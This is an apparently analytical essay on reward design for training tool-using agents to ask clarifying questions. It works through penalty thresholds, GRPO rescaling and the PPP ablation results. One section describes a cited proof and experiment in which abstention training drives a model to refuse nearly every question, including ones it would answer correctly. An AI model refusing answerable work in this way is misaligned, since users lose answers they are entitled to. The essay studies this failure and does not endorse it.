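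A small bonus can also have almost no effect. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) continued training a tool-using agent, already trained with GRPO, with simulated users who sometimes left out a needed value. The researchers added a bonus of 0.1 for any attempt to repair the gap, such as asking for the missing information. The bonus added to the task reward's signal in only 6.6% of groups, and 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the opening message. The researchers concluded that the reward was too sparse to teach the behavior. GRPO's rescaling magnifies a bonus only where the rollouts in a group differ in whether they earned it. PPP removes details from nearly every request, so its agent has many more chances to ask.

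A designer can make the bonus conditional on success so that agents don't collect it on failed tasks. *LexiHorizon* (2026) does this for an agent that searches through documents. The agent earns 0.005 per tool call, up to 0.15, multiplied by the score of its final answer, so extra searches earn nothing if the answer scores zero. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar condition whenever one reward is much easier to obtain than another. In their experiments, this improved results on the harder goal more than giving that goal a larger weight did.

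PPP could multiply its 0.05 bonus by the task reward in the same way, but it would also have to raise the upper limit above 1. Otherwise multiplying would remove the bonus from failures and clipping would remove it from successes. A disadvantage of the change is that, if an agent rarely asks and nearly always fails, a bonus on failed tasks may be the only reward for its first useful questions, before it has learned to use the answers. A designer could give the bonus on failures early in training and make it conditional on success later, when enough rollouts succeed.

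### When a hard question pays

The published formula also implies how useful a high-effort question must be before training favors it. Sun and colleagues do not report this threshold, but it follows from their penalties if we set the task reward to 1 for success and 0 for failure and leave out the preference reward and any bonus for silence. Let *p*₀ be the chance of success without asking and *p*₁ the chance after one high-effort question.

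Without clipping, the question costs 0.5 whether or not the task succeeds. Asking has an expected reward of *p*₁ − 0.5 and silence has *p*₀, so the question pays when

*p*₁ − *p*₀ > 0.5.

With clipping, a success after the question is worth 0.5, while a failure is worth 0 instead of −0.5. The expected reward for asking is therefore 0.5 × *p*₁, and the question pays when

*p*₁ > 2*p*₀.

A high-effort question raises the agent's expected reward only if it more than doubles the chance of success. Since *p*₁, the chance of success after asking, cannot exceed 1, this is impossible when the agent's chance without asking is already 0.5 or better.

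| Chance of success without asking | Chance needed without clipping | Chance needed with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | More than 0.55 | More than 0.10 |
| 0.2 | More than 0.7 | More than 0.4 |
| 0.4 | More than 0.9 | More than 0.8 |
| 0.5 or higher | Never pays | Never pays |

Clipping makes hard questions easier to justify when the agent's chance of success without asking is below 0.5, and the difference is greatest on the hardest tasks. If that chance is 0.05, asking only has to raise it to a little over 0.10 to increase the expected reward. Suppose the agent asks the user to spend an hour debugging, and the chance of success rises to 0.12. The expected reward rises from 0.05 to 0.06, so training favors the request, even though 88 of every 100 users would spend the hour and still not get a working fix. Without clipping, the expected reward for asking would be −0.38.

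For all-or-nothing tasks, clipping thus turns a fixed penalty into a discount of one half. It has the same weakness as the discount that Mukherjee and colleagues describe, because the user's effort does not reduce the agent's reward if the task fails. After two high-effort questions in the same rollout, even a success earns no reward, so a third cannot reduce it further.

Partial credit can change whether asking a question raises the expected reward. Sun and colleagues evaluate the bug-report agent by its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, but describe the task reward in training only as a measure of success. Suppose the reward is the F1 score, and a high-effort question reliably raises it from 0.3 to 0.7. After the penalty, the reward is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the agent does better by not asking. If 0.3 and 0.7 were instead the chances of complete success, asking would raise the expected reward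 from 0.3 to 0.7 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.35. A designer should work out the threshold for the actual task reward before choosing a penalty.

With a medium-effort question, a success is worth 0.9 after clipping. The user's reply contains no information, so the question normally leaves the chance of success unchanged and reduces the expected reward by a tenth. When that chance is 0.05, the loss is only 0.005. An easy question carries no penalty. If asking nothing earns no bonus, an easy question can raise the expected reward even when it slightly lowers the chance of success, for instance from 0.40 to 0.37, because it earns 0.05 on failures. PPP's question reward also doesn't limit the number of easy questions, so five score the same as one.

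### How the reward treats silence

Sun and colleagues give the bonus "if all queries are low-effort", but they don't say whether a rollout with no questions qualifies. Logically it does, since it contains no question above low effort. A programmer could also include it by accident, because Python's `all()` returns true for an empty list. In the group of eight, a failed rollout with no questions would then score 0.05 and rank above the successful rollout with two high-effort questions.

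Giving the bonus to silent rollouts would also defeat its purpose, which Sun and colleagues say is to encourage necessary questions, because a failed rollout with an easy question would score the same as a failed rollout without one. Silent rollouts probably don't get the bonus, since agents trained with it asked somewhat more than agents trained with the penalties alone. The README of *PPP-Agent*, the code that Sun, Zhou and colleagues released, lists `scripts/train_ppp.py` as the training script but does not describe the reward. Anyone who reuses the method should check how that script handles an empty list of questions and whether it clips rewards before computing the mean.

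It is also unclear whether training penalizes an agent for answering a vague prompt wrongly without asking a question. Sun and colleagues grade such answers as high effort in evaluation, but the training penalties they list apply only to questions the agent asks.

Adding the rule to training would have no effect on all-or-nothing tasks as long as PPP clips rewards at zero. A silent failure would score 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which clipping raises back to 0. Without clipping, the expected reward for silence would fall from *p*₀ to *p*₀ − 0.5(1 − *p*₀), and a high-effort question would earn more than silence when *p*₁ > 1.5*p*₀. An agent with a 0.4 chance of success without asking would need a chance above 0.6 after asking, compared with 0.9 if silent failures carried no penalty.

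Other training rewards do penalize missed questions. *PACT* (2026) trains a household-style assistant to choose between asking and acting at set points in its work. Acting without a question scores 1 if the question was unnecessary and −1 if it was needed. Asking scores 1 − *c* if the question was needed and −*c* if it wasn't, where *c* is the cost of asking. If *q* is the chance that the question is needed, these scores imply that the agent should ask when

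*q* > (1 + *c*)/3.

With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the agent should ask once the chance that a question is needed exceeds about 0.37. If failing to ask a needed question scored 0 instead of −1, the threshold would rise to 0.55.

The penalty is larger still in *When and What to Ask* (2026), which trains a model on questions with details removed. A judge has a list of the points that need clarifying. Answering before the model has the information it needs scores −2.0, and asking a clarifying question that covers none of the points scores −0.8, so even a useless question scores much better than a premature answer. A question that covers some of the points scores 0.8, and one that covers all of them scores 1.0. This gives the model a reason to ask about everything in one message, although such a message may be tiring to read and answer.

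*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) relies more on rewarding good questions than PPP, which has a single bonus of 0.05 and penalties of 0.1 and 0.5. Each HiL-Bench task has a list of blockers, which are obstacles the agent needs help with. A question about a blocker adds 0.3 to the reward, while an irrelevant question, or one about a blocker the user has already resolved, subtracts 0.1. Based on these amounts alone, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a one-in-four chance of addressing an open blocker. The agent also receives a final reward based on how many blockers it asked about, with a condition meant to stop it from avoiding questions altogether.

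All three methods require someone to establish in advance when a question is needed. PPP's evaluation rule instead infers that a question was needed if the prompt was vague, the agent asked nothing and its answer was wrong. This takes less work but is less accurate, because the agent may have failed by misreading the code, in which case no answer from the user would have helped. GRPO can also discourage silence through the task reward alone, but only if at least one rollout in the group contains a useful question, which is rare once an agent has almost stopped asking.

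### Users who forbid or demand questions

PPP's preference reward also changes how often the agent asks, and its penalties can be much larger than those for effort. If the user's preference is `no_ask`, the agent loses 1 if it asks any questions. Under `answer_more`, it loses 1 for each question short of three. Under `ask_many`, it loses 1 if it spreads its questions over several turns instead of asking them all in one message.

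The following table applies these rules to a successful rollout. All its questions are low-effort, and the agent asks each in a separate turn.

| User's preference | No questions | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No questions (`no_ask`) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| At least three questions (`answer_more`) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |
| All questions in one turn (`ask_many`) | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

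With a `no_ask` user, the agent gets a reward of 0.05 for solving the task after one easy question. It gets the same reward for failing without asking, because it complied with the preference. Asking therefore never increases the expected reward, even if it would raise the chance of success from 0 to 1. This may be right for a user who means the instruction literally, but the penalty is far too large for someone who finds questions annoying yet would rather answer one than redo the work.

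With an `answer_more` user, an agent that solves the task unaided gets no reward. It has to ask three questions, which should be easy, whether or not it needs the answers. The reward here measures only whether the agent asked as often as the user wanted, not whether the questions were worth the user's time.

When the agent asks can matter as much as how many questions it asks. The preference `only_begin` describes a user who answers questions only at the start, and the agent loses 1 for asking later. In the `TimeSeries` case, the agent asked its useful question after more than a dozen turns of trying to reproduce the error. With an `only_begin` user, that question would have reduced the reward for a correct fix from 1 to 0.05. To avoid the penalty, the agent would have had to ask before it knew what was confusing about the report. A user with the preference `first_try` wants the agent to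 try before asking, but the agent loses only 0.1 if it doesn't.

Some questions are penalized twice for the same fault. For example, a user who accepts only multiple-choice questions answers "I don't know" to any other kind. That reply makes the question medium-effort, which carries a penalty of 0.1, and violating the preference adds another 0.5. The total of 0.6 is more than the effort penalty for asking someone to debug a module. A technical question to an amateur is penalized 0.1 under each rule, or 0.2 in total.

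These preferences affect any average taken over PPP's simulated users. Suppose an agent asks `no_ask` users nothing, `answer_more` users three questions, and each of the other ten kinds of user in training one question. It averages 13/12, or about 1.1, questions per vague prompt, and `answer_more` users contribute 0.25 to that average. To find out what the effort penalties do, a designer should also count questions separately for users whose preferences don't concern frequency or timing.

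### The mix of vague and precise prompts

The 450 research puzzles used for training become 5,400 vague prompts and 450 precise ones, a ratio of twelve to one. Each vague prompt comes with a sampled preference.

The agent can learn from the precise prompts when not to ask. PPP doesn't directly penalize a redundant question, which counts as low effort because the prompt contains the answer. But any other question about a precise prompt is graded medium or high effort, because its answer isn't in the prompt. This gives the agent a reason to ask less when the prompt is complete, and Sun and colleagues report that their trained agent did.

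The proportion of vague to precise prompts matters most if the agent has trouble telling them apart. Suppose a high-effort question raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6 on vague prompts but leaves it at 0.65 on precise ones. With clipping, asking gains 0.1 in expected reward on a vague prompt and loses 0.325 on a precise one. An agent that always asks therefore gains about 0.07 per prompt when twelve of every thirteen prompts are vague, but loses about 0.11 per prompt when only half are.

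UserVille's agents can usually tell incomplete requests from complete ones by length alone, but an agent trained on less drastically shortened reports, like those of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, would have to notice which details are missing. For requests like these, a designer should match the share of incomplete ones in training to the share that real users send, or the agent will learn to ask too often or too rarely.

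## What the reward did to questions during training

Sun and colleagues used PPP to train Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance with 36 billion parameters. Training ran for 200 steps on two kinds of task, with GPT-5-Nano as the simulated user. In the software task, the agent reads a bug report, looks through the project's code and lists the functions that need changing. It cannot edit the code, so a rollout takes much less compute than a complete repair. The training bug reports come from SWE-Gym, and the 488 test reports come from SWE-Bench Verified, an expert-checked subset of SWE-Bench. In the research task, the agent answers puzzles from BrowseComp-Plus, using one tool to search and another to open pages. Sun and colleagues kept 100 of these puzzles for testing.

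### How Sun and colleagues scored the agents

Task success on the software task is the F1 score. On the research task, it is the percentage of puzzles for which the benchmark's checker accepts the agent's answer.

The low-effort share, which Sun and colleagues call the proactivity score, is the percentage of tasks on which the conversation gets a low-effort grade. A conversation fails if the agent answers a vague prompt wrongly without asking anything. It also fails if even one question takes medium or high effort to answer, because the hardest question sets the grade. This second rule works against agents that ask often. If each question has a 93% chance of being low effort, a conversation with one question passes 93% of the time and a conversation with three passes only 80% of the time, even though the agent chooses its questions equally well in both.

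The preference score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent asked questions in the way the user likes, counting only tasks with at least one question. For users who forbid questions, the score therefore includes only tasks on which the agent disobeyed.

The main results average over all twenty user preferences. Eight of these did not appear in training, and most of those eight concern the form of the question. For example, one user wants questions in Italian, another wants only capital letters, and a third wants a joke in every question.

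### More questions, most of them easy

Over training, the agent went from asking about 0.5 questions per software task to about 1.2, and nearly all the added questions were low-effort. On vague prompts, the share of tasks on which it asked any questions rose from 50% to 100% for the software task and from 51% to 85% for the research task. On precise prompts, that share stayed low.

If the counts and the ask rates describe the same software tasks, the untrained agent asked one question on about half of them and none on the rest. The trained agent asked one on every task and a second on at most a fifth of them. Training thus mostly taught the agent to ask a question where it would previously have asked none. Sun and colleagues probably measured the 100% ask rate with users who allow questions, because otherwise the agent must have ignored every user who forbade them.

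Medium-effort questions became more common and then less common, while high-effort questions stayed rare. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent first learned to ask more questions and later to ask better ones.

The way GRPO compares rollouts could produce this pattern. Suppose that early in training, four of eight rollouts ask one easy question and one that the user can't answer, then solve the task. Each gets a reward of 0.9, after a 0.1 penalty for the unanswerable question. The other four guess and fail, for a reward of 0. The advantages are +1 and −1, and they apply to whole rollouts, so training makes both questions more likely. Later, all eight rollouts ask the easy question and succeed, but four still add the unanswerable one. The rewards are now 1 and 0.9, and the rollouts with the unanswerable question get an advantage of −1. The penalty is the same at both stages, but it discourages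 the unanswerable question only once the rollouts no longer differ in whether they succeed.

Sun and colleagues also trained an agent with the task and preference rewards but without the question reward. It asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions, and the researchers describe it as becoming "less focused and lazy" because it increasingly relied on the user for information. Some of the extra questions may have come from the preference reward, which penalizes the agent for asking `answer_more` users fewer than three questions.

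### What the penalties and the bonus each did

The most informative experiment for a designer compares three agents, one trained with neither the penalties nor the bonus in the question reward, one with only the penalties, and one with both. Sun and colleagues report how many questions each agent asked on average and how many of them were good. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures.

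| Question reward in training | Questions | Good questions | Other questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.806 | 0.722 | 0.084 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 | 93% |

The agent trained with penalties alone asked 96% fewer bad questions than the one trained without a question reward, but it also asked 70% fewer good ones. Although the penalties apply only to medium- and high-effort questions, an agent cannot be sure in advance how the simulator will grade a question. If it expects one question in five to be medium effort and one in twenty to be high effort, the average penalty for asking is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.045. It will then drop any question whose expected benefit is smaller than that, including some that would have turned out to be easy.

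Adding the bonus raised the number of good questions by 41%, from 0.722 to 1.02, and left the number of bad ones almost unchanged. This recovered only 18% of the loss in good questions, and the agent with both parts still asked 57% fewer of them than the agent with neither. An average of 1.10 questions is about what one would expect, since the bonus is no larger for several easy questions than for one.

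The agent asked an average of 0.722 good questions per task, so at least 28% of tasks had no good question, and the share is higher if any task had two. If this experiment used the software task, where the untrained model asked about 0.5 questions, the penalties did not make the agent ask fewer questions than it did before training. They mostly limited the increase that the other rewards would have caused.

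Sun and colleagues do not define "good", name the task, or report whether the agents succeeded at it. They probably mean low-effort questions, because they describe the bonus as a reward for "good interaction" and give it when every question is low-effort. If so, a good question is one that the precise prompt answers, but it is not necessarily useful. The agent that asked 2.39 good questions may have asked for the same detail twice or for details irrelevant to the bug. Only the three agents' success rates could show how much it mattered to lose 70% of such questions.

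Because clipping cancels the bonus on fully successful tasks, some of the additional 0.30 good questions it restored may have been in tasks that the agent still failed. To find out, a designer would have to count good questions separately for successes and failures.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a different reward. The model answers queries, some of them ambiguous, and its reward combines the quality of the final answer, a measure of how much information the clarification adds, and a bonus tied to the decision to ask. Without the bonus, the model asked about far fewer of the ambiguous queries, and its answers after a clarification did not improve. Without either the bonus or the information measure, it asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous queries and 3.5% of clear ones.

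Question quality also fell without the bonus, and the share of clarification attempts that failed roughly doubled. In most of these failures, the model either answered its own question or restated the query without asking anything. Nothing comparable happened in PPP, where 90% of the questions were good even without the bonus. The penalties in PPP were probably enough to prevent bad questions, so that the bonus affected only how often the agent asked.

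The sparse bonus in *Not Every User Says It All* had no such effect. But PPP's agent already asked questions on half of the vague prompts before training, so many of its groups would have contained rollouts both with and without questions.

### Whether better questions improved the work

Sun and colleagues trained four versions of the agent with different combinations of rewards. The table shows each version's score out of 100 on vague prompts, alongside the scores of the untrained model and OpenAI's GPT-5.

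| Agent | Task success: software | Task success: research | Low-effort share: software | Low-effort share: research | Preference score: software | Preference score: research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 38.59 | 18.20 | 43.70 | 37.60 | 69.07 | 64.76 |
| Task reward only | 56.77 | 25.45 | 42.45 | 39.60 | 57.43 | 48.21 |
| Task and question rewards | 55.48 | 26.60 | 87.15 | 47.42 | 47.25 | 55.48 |
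| Task and preference rewards | 53.35 | 23.00 | 37.75 | 44.79 | 94.21 | 77.18 |
| All three (PPP) | 56.26 | 26.63 | 75.55 | 47.69 | 89.26 | 76.85 |
| GPT-5 | 55.83 | 22.50 | 36.60 | 43.15 | 12.96 | 71.36 |

The question reward clearly made the software questions easier to answer, doubling the share of low-effort questions whether or not the agent also had the preference reward. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that it helped the agent do the work. Without it, they say, agents ask many high-effort questions instead of asking about what is blocking them, and this may lower their task scores.

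Their evidence is a comparison of PPP with the agent that had only the task and preference rewards. Adding the question reward to that agent raised task success by 2.9 points on software and 3.6 on research. But in the same table, adding the question reward to the agent with only the task reward lowered success on software by 1.3 points and raised it on research by 1.2. In that software comparison, the low-effort share rose by almost 45 points, the largest improvement in questions in the table. If easier questions led to better work, the benefit should have been most visible there.

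The pattern makes more sense if the preference reward lowers success and the question reward offsets the loss. Adding only the preference reward to the task reward lowered success by 3.4 points on software and 2.5 on research. When the agent already had the question reward, adding the preference reward did no harm. An agent that has to ask some users at least three questions, with no penalty for bad ones, may well fill its context with useless replies. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would matter little to a designer who doesn't need a preference reward.

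Differences of this size may also be due to chance. The research scores come from 100 puzzles. If each puzzle appears once with each of the twenty preferences, for 2,000 attempts in total, the difference between two agents would have a standard error of about 1.4 points even if the attempts were independent. PPP's lead over the task reward alone is smaller, at 1.18 points. Training adds more variation, because two runs with identical settings can produce different agents. In *Not Every User Says It All*, three runs of one configuration on booking tasks differed by up to 6.1 points. Sun and colleagues report only one score for each version.

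The effect of the task reward alone is much clearer. Without questions, trained agents scored 44.11 on vague bug reports and 64.50 on precise ones. An agent that could ask questions but was rewarded only for task success scored 56.77, which closes about 62% of that gap. PPP closes about 60%. These percentages are rough because the scores for agents that could ask are averages over twenty kinds of user, including some who refuse to answer. Still, almost all the improvement in task scores came from learning to use answers, and agents learned this from the task reward alone. Adding the question reward kept task scores about the same while requiring much less effort from the user, which is a good reason to use it.

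The table also suggests that many of the questions PPP discouraged were unnecessary. The agents without a question reward asked far more often, and none did noticeably better work. This is only indirect evidence about the 70% of good questions that disappeared under the penalties, because the agent trained with penalties alone, where any harm from asking too little would be most likely to show up, has no published task score.

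Other experiments provide better evidence that the choice of question can improve the work. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a version of CLARITI without the reward for seeking important information, meaning the kinds that had predicted success in earlier tests, above all error messages. With this version, their coding agent, which also ran on Seed-OSS-36B, fixed 32.0% of the bugs instead of 36.8%, even though a slightly larger share of the questions were answerable. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* reports that training with its reward for asking about real obstacles raised both the quality of the questions and the share of tasks the agent completed. Both rewards favor relevant questions, whereas PPP's effort grades mainly measure whether the user has the answer.

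Asking more often may not help. In one experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* made parts of the simulated user's replies inaudible and warned the agent that replies might be incomplete. The agent asked five times as often after a reply with a gap. With 40% of sentences masked, success rose by 1.9 points for an untrained model and fell by 1.2 for a trained one. A single request at the right moment helped far more than asking whenever something was missing.

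### Where the question reward worked less well

On the research puzzles, PPP raised the low-effort share only from 37.60% to 47.69%, so more than half the conversations still failed. Some of these failures were silent wrong answers, but if the agent asked something on 85% of vague prompts, those account for at most 15 points. At least 37% of conversations must then have contained a medium- or high-effort question. In a research task, it is harder to tell what the user knows from what the agent should look up, since both are facts about the same person or company. For example, a question about an author's publications could concern either.

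On software, 24% of PPP's conversations failed the same test. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment on penalties and bonuses, in which the agent with both asked only 0.08 bad questions per task. At that rate, no more than 8% of conversations could contain one. The remaining failures could be wrong answers given without asking a question, but that would mean the agent did not ask on every vague prompt. More likely, Sun and colleagues ran the two evaluations with different mixes of users. Users who answer only multiple-choice questions, for example, would produce more medium-effort grades. The counts of good and bad questions are therefore more useful for comparing the three agents than for predicting absolute numbers with other users.

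The preference reward also conflicted with the question reward on the software task. The low-effort share fell from 87.15 to 75.55 when Sun and colleagues added the preference reward, and the preference score fell from 94.21 to 89.26 when they added the question reward. One cause may be that some users want at least three questions, and each additional question is another chance to fail the effort test. On the research task, the two rewards hardly affected each other's scores.

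Agents trained with the preference reward got steadily better at following all eight preferences that were missing from training. Agents trained without it improved on some of these at first, but began to disregard them after about 100 steps. For users who wanted their questions in JSON, a standard format for structured data, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.30. The model could easily write questions in JSON before training, but the other rewards gave it no incentive to keep doing so.

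### What the headline gain consists of

PPP averages 62.04 across the six scores in the table, compared with 45.32 for the untrained Seed-OSS-36B and 40.40 for GPT-5. Its lead is therefore 16.7 points over the untrained model and 21.6 points over GPT-5. In their abstract, however, Sun and colleagues describe 16.7 points as PPP's average lead over strong models, including GPT-5.

Only two of the six scores measure whether the agent did the task. They account for about a quarter of the gain over the untrained model and less than 4% of the gain over GPT-5. Nearly three fifths of the gain over GPT-5 comes from the preference score on software, where GPT-5 got 12.96 and PPP got 89.26. PPP beat GPT-5 by 0.43 points at finding the functions to change. That is a good result for a model with 36 billion parameters, but the overall gain of 21.6 points over GPT-5 is a very misleading measure of how much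 better PPP's work was.

The paper's introduction also presents the gap between 44.11 and 64.50 as the effect of interaction, although neither agent could ask questions. The gap is roughly the most that asking questions could recover.

### From finding bugs to fixing them

Sun and colleagues then gave the agent a harder task. It had been trained only to name the functions that needed changing, but now it had to edit the code and pass the project's tests. On vague versions of the first 100 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, its success rate rose from 0.29 before training to about 0.36 after. It went from asking about 0.10 questions per task to 1.8, more than it asked when it only had to locate the bug. Medium- and high-effort questions again increased and then decreased, and an even larger share of the questions were easy.

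On precise versions of the same tasks, the success rate fell slightly, from 0.558 to about 0.530. With 100 tasks, a drop of three points may be chance, but training did not make the agent better at repairing bugs in general. This makes it more likely that the improvement on vague prompts came from the questions. It could also have come from practice at locating bugs from little information, and a comparison with an agent trained on the task reward alone would have helped distinguish the two explanations. Seven additional repairs in 100 is also a small number to base a conclusion on.

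If the questions caused the improvement, the agent asked about 1.7 more questions per task to raise success by 0.07, or about 24 questions for each additional repair. By the rule that a question's benefit should exceed the effort of answering it, this is worthwhile only if the effort of answering one is worth less than about 4% of the value of a working fix to the user. PPP's reward has no penalty for easy questions, so it treats answering all 24 as no effort. That is nearly accurate for a user who can paste an error message in a few seconds, but if the user has to reopen the program and reproduce the fault each time, a penalty of even 0.05 per question would outweigh the gain.

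## When the penalty removes questions worth asking

A penalty can also remove questions that are worth the effort of answering. The agent incurs the penalty every time it asks, but it benefits only if the answer is useful and it uses the answer well. Untrained agents are bad at using answers, so training may teach them to stop asking before they have learned to use what they are told.

### How an agent learns to stop asking

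In the date-filter example, an answer raised the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, so with a penalty of 0.1, asking was worth 0.6 and not asking 0.4. If an untrained agent uses only one answer in five well, and otherwise does no better than if it had not asked, its chance of success after asking is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46. Its expected reward is then 0.36, so training favors not asking. The agent would have to use a third of the answers well for asking to be worth as much as not asking, but it can learn to do that only from rollouts in which it asks.

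As the agent stops asking questions, its average reward rises from 0.36 to 0.40, so the training curve looks like progress, even though an agent that had learned to use the answers would score 0.60.

Asking can even make an untrained model's work worse. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* tests this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on queries about financial tables. The score is again an F1, here measuring word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The model scored 0.312 when it answered directly and 0.177 when it had to ask a clarifying question first. Most of the queries were already clear, so many of the questions were pointless, but that alone should have left the score unchanged, not lowered it by more than two fifths.

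Once the agent rarely asks questions, GRPO has few chances to reinforce the ones that help. If the agent asks a question in a fraction *a* of its rollouts, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one question with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)⁸. The table's last column assumes 64 groups per training step, which matches PPP if PPP's batch size counts prompts.

| Ask rate | Groups with at least one question | Such groups per training step |
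|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 64 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 36 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | About one every two steps |

The agent learns to ask only from groups that contain a helpful question. If one question in five helps, then at an ask rate of 1% only 1.6% of groups contain a helpful one, or about one group per step. Removing the penalty at this point would not quickly bring the questions back, because the agent would still produce hardly any rollouts in which asking helps.

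### A proof for models that refuse to answer

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove a similar result for models that can refuse to answer. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ, and a refusal scores 0. If the model has a chance *q* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*m* = *q* − λ(1 − *q*).

This is positive when *q* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4, a model that maximized its score would answer whenever it was more than 80% likely to be right. Che and colleagues show that training can instead make the model refuse every question, including ones it would almost certainly get right.

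Let *P* be the probability that the model answers, and let *v* be the internal score that determines it, with *P* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Training changes *v*. Many training methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' choices differ. For a single prompt, the combined push on *v* is

*P*(1 − *P*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)],

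where *v*₀ is the original model's value of *v*. The term *m* is the learning signal from the reward, and the term with β pulls the model back toward its starting point. The factor *P*(1 − *P*) multiplies both. It equals 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. As refusals take over, the reward signal and the pull back to the original model therefore fade together.

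The pull eventually matches the opposing force because *v* − *v*₀ keeps growing, but by then the model hardly ever answers. With β = 0.01, Che and colleagues give an example in which the two forces balance at an answer probability of about 10⁻¹³. The usual KL penalty is so weak here because it averages over what the current model does, and a model that never answers produces no answers to compare with the original's. If the original model answered 88% of questions, refusing all of them gives a divergence of only ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which subtracts 0.02 from the reward at β = 0.01. The reverse form of the divergence averages over what the original model did. It would grow without limit, so the model would still answer some questions, but it is not the standard choice.

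The collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question must lose points on average.
- Refusing must be an action the model can choose during training.
- All prompts must share the mechanism that decides whether to answer, and this mechanism must be limited in how sharply it can separate them.

The third condition lets wrong answers on hard questions suppress right answers on easy ones. If every prompt had its own independent *v*, each would settle at *v*₀ + *m*/β, which is high where answering earns a positive reward on average and low where it doesn't. Under the three conditions, the average training reward rises from a negative value toward zero, so the curve again looks like improvement. The remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* units of training.

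The proof covers simplified models, so Che and colleagues also trained real ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of trivia questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. The mix included enough hard questions that answering everything lost points. The model had to start each response with one of two words, one meaning "answer" and the other "refuse". On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When they forced it to answer the same questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

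The reward signal from questions the model usually got wrong caused the collapse. In a control run, the researchers removed that signal and changed nothing else, and the median probability of answering stayed at 1.000. GRPO's rescaling cannot explain the collapse, because the researchers used a training algorithm that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

In a single run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of answering collapsed by step 10, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on at least half of the questions. PPP trains for 200 steps, so its training would end long before a recovery that slow.

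### Applying the result to questions

Applying Che and colleagues' result to clarifying questions is an inference, because they did not train agents to ask users anything. The formula for the push on *v* holds for any choice between two actions. Here, *P* is the probability of asking, and *m* is the gain from asking after the penalty, *p*₁ − *p*₀ − *c*. The first condition is then that asking every time does worse than never asking. This is likely if the agent uses answers badly or if most requests are already complete. Such an agent could stop asking even on the minority of requests where a question would clearly be worth the penalty.

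There are also reasons to expect a milder collapse. A refusal ends the task with a score of zero, while an agent that doesn't ask keeps working and learning from the task reward. An agent can ask at many points and phrase the question in many ways, whereas the experiments reduced the choice to one word. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text. PPP has no penalty for easy questions, which may be why its penalties reduced the number of good questions by 70% instead of eliminating them.

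The KL penalty does little to keep an agent from abandoning questions, and it can make that change harder to reverse. If the original model asks on half its tasks, an agent that never asks has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7. If the original model asks on one task in a thousand, an agent that asks on half has a divergence of about 2.8, four times as much. So if a designer resumes training from an agent that has stopped asking, and uses that agent as the new reference, the penalty makes it harder for the agent to start asking again.

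Che and colleagues also found that GRPO's rescaling can cancel the size of a penalty, just as it cancels the size of PPP's bonus. If a group contains one wrong answer and the rest are refusals, the wrong answer gets the same advantage whether λ is 1 or 9. Likewise, if all eight rollouts in a group succeed and only one contains a penalized question, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 regardless of the penalty's size. If the rollout with the question succeeds and the other seven fail, it gets +2.65.

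Suppose the agent would complete half of all requests unaided and fail the other half, and can't tell which are which. Asking a question would let it complete 70% of the tasks it would otherwise fail. Asking every time would raise the average success rate by 0.35, well above a penalty of 0.1, so the agent should ask. But when only one attempt in a group asks, it gets an advantage of +2.65 in only 35% of groups. In the other 65%, the question either wasn't needed or didn't help, and the attempt gets −2.65. Training therefore makes questions rarer. In this simplified case, GRPO would encourage questions only if they turned failure into success on more than half of all tasks, however small the penalty.

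Clipping rewards at zero, as PPP does, removes the negative advantage from questions that fail to help. But the 50% of questions that weren't needed would still outweigh the 35% that turned a failure into a success. In practice, the rollouts without questions in a group usually include both successes and failures. This increases the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the penalty again has some effect.

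Che and colleagues remedy this by removing refusal as an action during training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence. The training reward combines correctness with a score for how well the confidence matches the results, and a confidence threshold applied after training determines which answers are withheld. With this threshold, the share of questions Qwen2.5-1.5B answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

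In an equivalent remedy for questions, the agent would estimate in every rollout how much an answer would help, and a separate rule would decide whether to send the question. Checking those estimates would require rollouts of the same task with and without an answer from the simulated user. No experiment yet supports this possible extension.

### Rewarding the decision to ask

CIGAsk, the training method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, is a more direct attempt to keep the model from staying silent. It trains a model to answer queries such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table that lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model may ask up to three questions of a user simulated by GPT-4o.

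To reward the information that a reply adds, the method uses a frozen copy of the model, which training never changes. It compares the probability that this copy gives to the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

information gain = log *P*(correct answer, with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without the reply).

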